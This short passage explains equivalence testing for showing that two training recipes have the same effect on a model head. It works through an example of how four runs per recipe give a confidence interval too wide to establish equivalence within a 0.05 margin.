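To argue that two recipes give a head the same effect, a researcher needs an equivalence test. They decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Suppose the margin is 0.05 of the gap and the observed difference is 0.02. With four runs per recipe and a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, the 95% interval is about −0.15 to 0.19, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with one nearly four times the margin. Equivalence tests usually use the 90% interval, but even if the observed difference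 were exactly zero, the researcher would need more than 20 runs per recipe to fit that interval inside the margin.
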